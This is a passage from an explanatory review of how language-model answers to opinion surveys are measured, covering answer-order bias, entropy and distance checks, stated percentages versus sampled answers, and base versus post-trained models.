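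The base models behaved much like this. Their adjusted answers had an entropy of about 1, the maximum, regardless of the question or the size of the model. The entropy of the post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but their answers were still generally more spread out than people's. GPT-4's answers came closest to the human ones, but they were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. In models above 70 billion parameters, post-training moved the answers towards the census, but they remained closer to uniform.

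These results don't prove that the models had no information about people's answers. A strong enough bias toward a letter will outweigh anything else that affects the choice, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to handle multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Census questions are also an odd test of opinion, since they cover personal facts, such as sex and health insurance, that don't apply to a model.

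Averaging over answer orders can hide the collapse that a test for value flattening is meant to detect. A model that always picks A gives a single answer with complete certainty in every order, yet its averaged answers are uniform and so have high entropy. Researchers can detect this by also reporting the entropy within each order.

### Telling opinions from an even spread

On face recognition, which divides the public, the random model's total variation distance was only 0.25. Suppose the same 100 people also say whether the police should publish how often they use the technology, and their answers split 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1. The random model still puts 20% on each option, so its distance is (0.70 + 0.15 + 0.17 + 0.19 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.70.

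The same arithmetic applies to two groups that answer one question. If one group is divided and the other mostly agrees, the random model will be closer to the divided group, and a researcher might conclude that it represents that group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that real models also seemed to match a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. This held for the populations of US states and for the groups and countries in the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. On the US opinion surveys, three large post-trained models did not follow the pattern before adjustment, but they did after it.

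This gives a simpler explanation for some of the early findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were most aligned with people who were lower-income, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. Within the income, ideology and religion categories, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform. The models seemed to represent people aged 65 and over and widowed people poorly, and these groups had the least uniform answers within the age and marital-status categories.

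A valid test therefore needs questions on which people agree as well as questions that divide them. It should also check whether the entropy of the model's answers rises and falls with the entropy of people's answers. The table shows both checks for four models. The letter model's answers are averaged over only two orders, the usual one and its reverse.

| | Distance, divided question | Distance, consensus question | Entropy, divided question | Entropy, consensus question |
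|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | | | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Majority | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter, two orders | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Matching | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

Averaged over those two orders, the letter model puts 35% on each end of the scale and 10% on each option in between, which happens to closely resemble a polarised public. On the divided question, it beats the random model and has the same entropy as people's answers. Its choices don't depend on the content of the answers, but only the consensus question reveals this.

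The entropy check isn't enough by itself either. A model that reversed the consensus answers, with 90% strongly opposed, would have exactly the right entropy but a distance of 0.93.

### Results for newer models

Order effects persist in models released after GPT-4. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using questions from the World Values Survey. All nine models favoured the last option, though larger models were generally more robust.

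*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers reversed the order of the answer options, 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were fully robust, compared with 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Size is not the only factor, because the small Mistral 7B was almost as robust as Gemini, at 68%.

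Order can also shift averages considerably. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the answer scale moved the mean answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point scale that is 0.8 of a step, enough to turn a neutral average into mild support.

The direction of the bias varies between models and types of question, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every model's answers. Many of the earlier models favoured A, while those that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option. In *RBCorr* (2026), which used questions with correct answers, models leaned towards "no" on yes/no questions and towards the option labelled "1" on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their choices were more even on four-option questions. Larger and instruction-tuned models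 were again less biased.

Newer post-trained models, by contrast, tend not to give near-uniform answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided order effects by having three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about the economy in their own words, without seeing the options. A second model then assigned each reply to one of the four options. The post-trained versions had average total variation distances of 0.37 to 0.46 from the human answers, worse than the 0.27 a uniform distribution would have scored, because their answers were too narrow.

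The base models scored 0.25 to 0.27, about the same as the uniform distribution. On Wasserstein distance, however, they beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons, so even when they missed the exact option, their answers usually fell nearer the right part of the scale than an even spread would. They seem to have had some information about people's opinions.

Boelaert and colleagues likewise found that a model's answers varied little on each topic but were strongly biased, in a direction that changed unpredictably from topic to topic. They call this pattern "machine bias". It is nearly the opposite of uniform answering, but it also undermines claims that a model represents a particular group, because a model that sides with one group on taxes may side with another on immigration.

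More capable models don't necessarily answer more like human respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) compared 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with Lithuanian employees on 68 workplace questions. Each model answered as 100 real respondents, based on a short profile of each. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest release resembled the human sample less than an earlier release did, by more than sampling noise. The newest release didn't clearly resemble the sample more in any of the lines. The best model scored 0.813 out of 1, slightly below the 0.824 scored by a statistical formula that was fitted to other respondents' answers and didn't use the meaning of the questions.

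However, a second sample of 100 real people scored lower than the best models. With samples this small, the score can't show whether the best models are worse than real respondents. The audit also measured how closely models' answers resembled a human sample's, not how much they depended on answer order. Still, it suggests that progress in other areas has not automatically made models better at answering surveys as people do.

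### Whether models have the same biases as people

Order and wording affect people's answers too. If models had the same biases to the same degree, a researcher could fairly compare their answers with people's on the same questionnaire.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested this by changing questions in ways known to sway people and in ways known not to. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models generally did not change their answers as people do. Models trained on human feedback were less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to those that don't.

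*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with any statement regardless of its content, and it affects people's answers by roughly 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) objected that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested for it with only 176 questions, all reworded with phrases such as "don't you agree", which can sway people for reasons other than acquiescence. In its own test of 37,975 question variations, models tended to answer "no" in English, the reverse of the human bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

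The preference for the last option is also the opposite of the human tendency, cited by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, to favour options near the start of a list. So giving people and models the same questionnaire doesn't cancel the distortions, and a method that works for people needs separate testing on models.

### Letter choices and written answers

The option letter a model is most likely to output first may also differ from the answer in its full reply, which is what a user would read. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six post-trained models, using 414 questions from OpinionQA, each in ten random orders. They disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller version refused about half the questions, and refusals explained a large part of the mismatch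 but not all of it.

A small formatting detail could largely determine the first-token result. When the prompt included a dummy question with the answer "C", the largest Llama's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time. C was the most probable letter 32.1% of the time when the prompt instead told the model to start its reply with a letter.

In five of the six models, written answers changed less than letter choices when the order changed. Some of this stability may come from refusals, since a model can decline to answer regardless of the order. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose letter choices and written answers agreed. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust.

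Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, questioned the multiple-choice format. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 political statements. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, 10 had pressed the models to choose one of the four answers.

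Röttger and colleagues removed that pressure and gave the test to ten models. Zephyr and three GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. They then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model argued for both sides in 63% of them, argued for one side in 22%, and refused to answer in only 6%.

A reply that sets out both sides may satisfy Overton pluralism. A forced-choice test makes the model pick one side, so the test itself can produce the flattening it measures.

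Next, they asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in its own writing. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. This one-way shift could come from a preference for later options, since the two "agree" options always came last, or from a general tendency to disagree when writing essays. The experiment shows that the two formats give different results, but not which one is closer to the model's usual behaviour on political topics.

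Answer format still affects somewhat newer models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) compared multiple-choice, rating-scale and open versions of the same questions on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Changing the format sometimes reversed the ranking of the models. In one example, a boy fears failing because maths is too hard, while a girl finds the class too easy. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list of answers but wrote "the boy" when it had no list.

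Other evidence is more reassuring. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. *MillStone* (2025) describes a similar result for value judgments, with models of at least 34 billion parameters sometimes more consistent than people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a model's overall political leaning stays in the same direction across questionnaires. A model with a stable overall leaning could still reverse its position on many individual statements. The overall leaning is enough to place the model left or right of centre, but a study of how it trades privacy against safety depends on the individual answers.

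### Remedies and what they cost

Randomising the order of the answer options is the standard remedy, but the number of possible orders grows quickly. Five options have 120 orders and seven have 5,040. Covering every order in a survey of 1,000 five-option questions would take 120,000 prompts for each model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used every order for questions with up to six answers, but at most 50 orders for OpenAI's models because of the price.

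Rotation requires fewer prompts. Repeatedly moving the first answer to the end pairs each of the five answers with each letter exactly once, so the same survey needs 5,000 prompts. But rotation breaks up a scale that runs from one extreme to the other, and people rarely see such scales in a scrambled order. Merzlyakova and colleagues used six orders per question, combining rotations with reversals.

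Reversing the scale needs only two prompts per question and keeps the scale intact. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) did this by leaving the numbers in place and reversing their labels. However, the middle option stays in the middle, so reversal can't correct a preference for that position. Averaging over the two orders can also be misleading, as it was for the letter model. *Stance Drift* (2026) kept the usual order from positive to negative, on the grounds that real questionnaires use it, and reversed it as a check. The reversal changed its summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. Order effects don't ruin every result, but researchers need to run this check to know whether they affect a particular one.

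A complete average cancels a model's letter preference, but it doesn't recover what the model would have answered without that bias, and it makes the model look less opinionated than it is. If a model chose by letter half the time and matched the public the other half, its adjusted answers would lie halfway between the public's and a uniform distribution, at a distance of 0.125 on face recognition.

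A researcher can instead estimate the bias and correct for it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to choose each option in neutral contexts that contain no survey question, then discounts its survey answers accordingly. This requires few extra prompts, but someone has to decide which contexts count as neutral. If a model really tends to approve of things, the correction will remove some of that approval along with the bias.

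Scoring the probability of each option's full text, rather than its letter, avoids much of the problem with labels. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compares this method with letter probabilities and written answers. According to *GYROval*, all three were substantially biased, but full-text scoring was the most robust, which contradicts the earlier work favouring written answers. Full-text scoring also suits base models, which often don't follow instructions. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) uses it for that reason and adjusts for length, since longer answers are automatically less probable. The method needs detailed access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't give.

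Letting the model write freely and coding its answer afterwards comes closest to ordinary use. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) also argues that open questions avoid suggesting answers the model would not otherwise have given. Researchers then need to check the coding. Röttger and colleagues' classifier agreed with human labels at least 99% of the time, but it only distinguished agreement, disagreement and neither. Grief-Albert and colleagues' classifier assigned each answer to one of four survey options, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues reached 99% accuracy with a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies, and 96% with only 80.

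Open answers also take far more computing. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested whether the extra computing makes answers more consistent. They asked ten open-weight models to answer as individual American and German survey respondents, with the options in original and reversed order, and with and without letters or numbers. They measured how well each model's answers agreed across these versions, again with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27 and coded open answers 0.76. Restricting the model's output to the listed options scored 0.74, with a small fraction of the computing that open answers needed. With models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, every method did poorly.

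Restricting the output of large models makes them more consistent but also removes refusals and balanced replies. Adding a refusal option preserves some of this information, though it can change the other answers. Kreutner and colleagues found that when they removed the "don't know" or refusal option, 76% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers and 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's remained fully robust.

The researcher must then decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses to answer the face-recognition question in 60 of 100 runs, and its other 40 answers match the public's shares exactly. If the researcher drops the refusals, the total variation distance is 0. If refusal counts as a sixth answer, which none of the 100 people gave, the distance is 0.60. The researcher can report both distances and the refusal rate without any extra runs. Refusals also shrink the sample, so at this rate the researcher needs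 about 250 runs to get 100 usable answers.

Base models often reply to survey questions with a non-answer or a list of several options. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* found far more invalid replies from base models than from instruction-tuned ones, while fewer than 1% of people's responses were invalid. If a researcher drops invalid replies, a comparison between base and post-trained models may partly reflect which replies were usable.

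In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) shows that the choice of prompt and sampling method can make a model seem closer to people or further from them than it is, and recommends dozens of samples per question. Taking 30 samples in each of five rotations requires 150 replies per question.

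## Describing a population's views versus answering as its members do

Researchers who compare a model with survey data usually have it answer each question as a respondent would. They can also ask it to estimate what share of people chose each answer. The two methods often give very different results, even for the same model and question.

### Three ways to obtain an answer distribution

*First-token probabilities* require only one prompt, but they depend on the order and labels of the options. *Repeated sampling* requires running the prompt many times. If the model always replies with a single letter, the share of replies choosing each option approaches that option's first-token probability as the number of runs grows, unless the researcher changes the sampling settings. For *stated percentages*, the model estimates in its reply what percentage of people would choose each option.

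Suppose an assistant answers "strongly favour" every time someone asks it about police face recognition. The total variation distance between its answers and those of the 100 people is 0.65, the same as the majority model's. When asked to estimate the public's answers, the same assistant gives 30%, 25%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which is only 0.15 from the true shares. A researcher who measured only how well the assistant estimates other people's answers would miss how narrow its own answers are, which the first distance shows.

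Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, introduced this comparison for opinion surveys. They first told the model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip, so it had nothing to estimate. Its first-token probabilities for H and T were still far from the given ones. Its answers were much closer when it wrote out the percentages or a string of 30 flips.

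They then asked five models to represent groups such as Democrats or the people of a particular country. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table shows two models' average total variation distances from the human answers.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
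| String of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| First-token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.469 |

A uniform distribution scored 0.363. GPT-4 did much worse than the uniform distribution on one measure and much better on another. Meister and colleagues conclude that studies based on first-token probabilities had underestimated the models. This is true of the models' ability to report people's opinions, but the finding that the models' own answers are narrow still holds.

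They also defined a *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, the percentage by which the error of the 30-answer string exceeds the error of the stated percentages. It was 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Chance may account for some of this gap, because even 30 random draws from the human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. The much larger gap between first-token probabilities and stated percentages involves no random draws, so it is stronger evidence.

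On the US opinion questions and the book survey, crowd workers were no better than GPT-4 at estimating opinions. Their estimates had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's. Meister and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

### Why a model may not sample from a distribution it can state

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction changed which answer the model gave, but not how much its answers varied. Across five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer at a time and 0.03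 when it listed 20 answers.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, barely helps. If *g* is the gap between the model's raw scores for the top two answers, the first answer is e^(g/T) times as likely as the second at temperature T. The gap in the 70/30 task was 14.75, so the second answer would appear about once in 2.5 million runs at the usual temperature of 1, and about once in 1,600 at 2, the highest OpenAI allows. Reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. Researchers can rescale recorded probabilities using any temperature, which may be why temperature scaling worked for GPT-4 in the earlier study.

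Different runs produced nearly the same sequence of 20 answers, so the model seems to have composed a representative list rather than made 20 random choices. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of only one answer, the problem returned. A list of answers is therefore better evidence of what a model can describe than of how its separate replies vary.

The same problem appeared with real opinion questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 short demographic profiles and had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each person. The average distance from the survey results was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the model's stated percentages. Choosing profiles that matched each question's actual respondents did not help. In a separate test, they ran 100 profile-question pairs 50 times each, and 57 pairs produced the same answer every time.

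Each profile listed only six attributes, such as age, income and party, and people who share all six still disagree. If the model always gives the same answer for a profile, its answers don't reflect that disagreement, even though one real person asked the same question 50 times might also give the same answer.

Post-training appears to be a major cause. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after successive stages of post-training. Further training Qwen2.5 on code and other text without instructions did not have this effect. The researchers had used different prompts for base and post-trained models, so they also kept the prompt fixed and applied increasing fractions of the post-training changes to a base model. The error again rose, from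 0.198 to 0.459.

Newer models differ in how severe the problem is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in at least 95% of runs on each of six tasks that called for varied answers, though its answers varied more on one task in a second set. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time on the 70/30 task, close to the 70% target, but 46% of the time when it should have chosen evenly among five numbers, or 20% each.

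Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show that training can reduce the error. They took groups of 64 replies from a small Qwen model and rewarded each reply according to how rare its answer was in the rest of the group:

reward = 2 × (target share − share among the other replies)

Suppose 60% of the other replies are "strongly favour" when the target is 35%. Another "strongly favour" reply earns 2 × (0.35 − 0.60) = −0.50. If only 5% of the other replies are "strongly oppose" and the target is 30%, another "strongly oppose" reply earns 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = +0.50.

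When the prompt included the target percentages, training reduced the error beyond what chance would produce to 0.03–0.04 on GlobalOpinionQA questions and a task about drawing coloured balls, compared with 0.25 at the best temperature setting. Training also removed more than half of the error when the model had to infer the percentages, for instance from the respondent's country. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

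### Base and post-trained models on the same questions

Grief-Albert and colleagues call answering as members of a population *emulation* and stating what percentage of the population gives each answer *estimation*. If post-training narrows a model's answers but teaches it to follow instructions, base models should be better at emulation and post-trained models better at estimation. To test this, the researchers also asked the models in their study of 59 economic questions to estimate the percentages.

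For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat". The post-trained models were told to answer as a survey participant. Each model wrote 100 replies per question. For estimation, the prompt listed the answer options, and the models gave a percentage for each.

The researchers repeated this with no group specified and for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. The table shows errors averaged over all seven conditions, as total variation distance (TV) and Wasserstein distance in scale steps (W).

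| | Estimation, TV | Estimation, W | Emulation, TV | Emulation, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
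| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | not tested | not tested |
| Uniform distribution | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. Post-training improved estimation for the two larger models but made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter one, which was slightly worse than a uniform guess. That model's error was fairly low for the public as a whole (0.175) but high for particular groups, such as very liberal people (0.387). Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates by a wide margin.

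Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the differences between groups. They measured the distance between the two groups' answers in each of the 15 pairs and compared the models' distances with the survey's. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their size in the survey, and the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The base models were also better at reproducing which groups were far apart and which were close, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

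When a model's answers vary too little within each group, they can exaggerate the differences between groups, even without any specific stereotype. If 55% of one group and 45% of another answer yes to a yes/no question, the groups differ by 10 percentage points. A model that always gives each group's majority answer makes them differ by 100 points. Other studies also find exaggerated group differences, though this mechanism may not explain all of those findings.

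Grief-Albert and colleagues consider whether post-training teaches a model to play a single character, the helpful assistant, so that when told to answer as a Democrat, it gives an assistant's impression of one. Another possible explanation is that post-training makes all of a model's output less varied. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and using different prompts for base and post-trained models may have contributed to the gap. The experiment also covers only one topic, and nobody outside the leading labs can run the same comparison on those labs' largest models, because the base versions are not public.

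### When a model's answer contradicts its own estimate

A model's estimate and its answer can differ in their top option as well as their spread. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three post-trained models to represent the people of 66 countries and regions on the World Values Survey. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest first-token probability. For example, a model might report that most people in a country agree with a statement, then disagree with it when asked to answer as a typical resident.

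The stated percentages were closer to the survey results overall, but mainly because their spread was more realistic. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first-token distributions were much too narrow, at 0.17 to 0.51, and the stated percentages were somewhat too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87. The two methods were about equally good at picking an option at or near the most common human answer.

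Flat estimates can make a model seem to represent a population it has little information about. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 for percentages without naming a country, its estimates matched Mongolia's answers second best among the 66 populations. The model's training data included almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were close to uniform, so flat estimates fit them well. The random model scores well on divided questions for the same reason.

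Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

balanced = w × first-token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They choose *w* so that the result keeps the overall shape of the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the first-token probabilities. Suppose a model states the face-recognition shares exactly, but its first-token probabilities put 90% on "favour" and 10% on "strongly favour". With *w* = 0.2, the balanced distribution is 30%, 34%, 4%, 8% and 24%. "Favour" now comes first, as it does in the model's own answers, but the distance from the public rises from 0 to 0.14.

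Across six models and three surveys, the balanced distribution had the same top answer as the first-token probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages. The average distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The method was designed to produce the higher agreement, so that agreement doesn't reveal anything new about the models, and users never receive replies drawn from the balanced distribution. The 37% disagreement is more useful because it shows that a model can estimate a population's views well and still give a different answer itself. However, that result is based on one-letter answers, which may differ from what the model writes in ordinary use.

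### Does sampling hide plurality?

Even a model that sampled perfectly would show each user only one answer. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that sampling hides the plurality it is supposed to represent. They imagine a model that answers the question "Is Earth flat or round?" in proportion to a US opinion survey. About one user in ten would read that the Earth is flat, with no sign that anyone disagrees. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single reply that reports the division of opinion and the scientific evidence. Their objection also applies when none of the opinions is false.

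They also dispute the assumption that a good model should vary its answers at all. Suppose someone asks a model to guess how a randomly chosen member of the public answered the face-recognition question. If it always says "strongly favour", it will be right 35% of the time. If it samples from the true distribution, it will be right only 0.35² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.10² + 0.30² = 26.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer may therefore be predicting well, in which case the researcher's mistake is to treat its predictions as a sample.

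This explains some of the collapse under persona prompts, which often ask what a certain kind of person would say. It is a weaker explanation when the prompt explicitly asks the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same conflict between accuracy and variety when it tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately but tended to understate how much people's responses varied. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues improved both accuracy and variety by training on more varied data, so improving one does not always worsen the other.

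The best reply to the plurality objection is that whether it holds depends on who sees the answers. A researcher who simulates 1,000 townspeople sees all 1,000 answers and needs them to differ. If every simulated resident replied that 35% of the town strongly favours face recognition, the researcher would have the same poll result 1,000 times and no individual views. Wagner and Abend are right about a person who asks one question and reads one reply.

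### Which method suits which use

For an assistant, the relevant evidence is a large sample of full replies to the questions users actually ask. Counting the positions across these replies shows whether the assistant always favours one side. Evaluators also have to check whether each reply mentions the competing views, because a user who reads only one reply won't see how the replies vary. An assistant that accurately states what percentage of a population holds each view can describe the disagreement when asked, but may not do so in ordinary use.

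Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a reply could give each reasonable answer with the percentage of people who support it. That would address Wagner and Abend's objection, but the user would not learn from the percentages alone why people hold each view.

When a model is used to simulate individual respondents, a researcher should sample repeatedly, both across profiles and within each profile. Base models have an advantage here, though their replies are harder to use. With a post-trained model, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question can restore some variety. In Jang and colleagues' test, this reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the differences between Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones.

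Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and using an ordinary random-number program to draw the answers. This works for a single multiple-choice question. But if the program draws the answer to each question separately, a simulated resident might strongly oppose face recognition and strongly favour every other form of surveillance, a combination few real people hold.

Averaging percentages over many profiles can also hide flattening. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30 profiles per group each state a full set of percentages, then averaged them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, profiles with a single attribute, such as sex, had an average distance of 0.151 from the human answers. For more detailed profiles that a model invented or inferred from other data, the distance was between 0.160 and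 0.192. But 30 identical profiles would have a distance of zero if each stated the group's true percentages, so the averaged result can't show whether the simulated people differ from one another.

For a forecast of opinion, stated percentages are the natural choice because the user wants an estimate of the whole population, not individual answers. They also usually have the smallest error. The main risk is an estimate that spreads opinion too evenly across the answers. For example, 90% strongly agree that police should publish how often they use face recognition, and a forecast that is too even would overstate disagreement.

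## Disagreement within groups, between groups and across questions

The distances in the previous sections mostly compare answers to one question at a time. A model can match the public's totals on every question and still be wrong about who disagrees with whom and which opinions go together.

Suppose the 100 people in the face-recognition example belong to two groups of 50, perhaps supporters of two parties. Group A's counts, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", are 25, 12, 3, 4 and 6, and group B's are 10, 8, 2, 6 and 24. The totals are still 35, 20, 5, 10 and 30. Group A leans in favour and group B leans against, but 10 people in group A oppose face recognition and 18 in group B favour it.

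### Splitting variance into two parts

Variance measures how spread out answers are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, here with the answers coded from +2 to −2. For any division of people into groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Larger groups count for more in both the between-group and within-group parts of the variance. The public's total variance is 2.86. The group means are 0.92 and −0.52, each 0.72 from the overall mean of 0.20, so the between-group part is 0.72² = 0.52. The other 2.34 is disagreement within the groups. Group membership explains 0.52 / 2.86 = 18% of the variance, a share that statisticians call η² (eta-squared).

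Three versions of the matching model all reproduce the public's totals exactly. The "blind" version gives both groups the overall shares. The "swapped" version gives each group the other's answers. The "sorted" version gives the 50 most favourable answers to group A and the rest to group B.

| | Mean, group A | Mean, group B | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Share between groups |
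|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 0.92 | −0.52 | 2.34 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Matching, blind | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.86 | 0 | 0% |
| Matching, swapped | −0.52 | 0.92 | 2.34 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Matching, sorted | 1.70 | −1.30 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 79% |
| Caricature | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 100% |

The three matching versions have a total variation distance of 0 from the public. Splitting the variance into within-group and between-group parts distinguishes the blind and sorted versions from the public, but not the swapped version, so a researcher also has to compare the group means.

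Overall totals can also look right because two errors cancel. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, in which 30% of one and 70% of the other agree with a statement, or 50% overall. A simulated sample puts 70% of its people in the first group and overstates agreement by 10 points in both. Its total is 52%, close to the true figure. Correcting the group sizes raises the total to 60%, because the error in group sizes had offset most of the overstated agreement.

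### Do models flatten groups or exaggerate them?

The well-known finding that models erase the variety within groups seems to contradict another well-known finding, that models exaggerate the differences between groups and don't flatten groups at all.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. They also told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of a person with each identity. The open questions included what life in America is like for a member of the group and what the person thinks about immigration. For each identity, they compared 100 replies from people with 100 from each model.

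They measured variety by the amount of rare wording in the replies, two measures of how far apart the replies were in meaning, and the number of points the replies covered on a five-point scale. For nearly every identity, model and measure, the models' replies were less varied than people's. The two GPT models typically covered only three of the five points. People rated their own replies on this scale while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which weakens the comparison, but the three text-based measures don't have this problem. Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and even then only the rare-wording measure reached the human level.

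All four models had further training to follow instructions, which is a more likely cause of the lost variety than training to predict text. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the loss to training that rewards the most likely text, but as Sorensen and colleagues argued, training to predict text should reward a realistic spread of answers.

The same study asked people to imitate groups they didn't belong to. When models spoke as a person with impaired vision about life in America, their replies were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 spoke as such a person about immigration, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A model can therefore make a group sound distinctive in a way that the group's members do not.

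The second finding comes from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. It calculated η² for people and for models, and called the difference the *stereotyping index*. In the US survey, political views explain about 10% of the variance in people's answers about gender roles, but 60–69% of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

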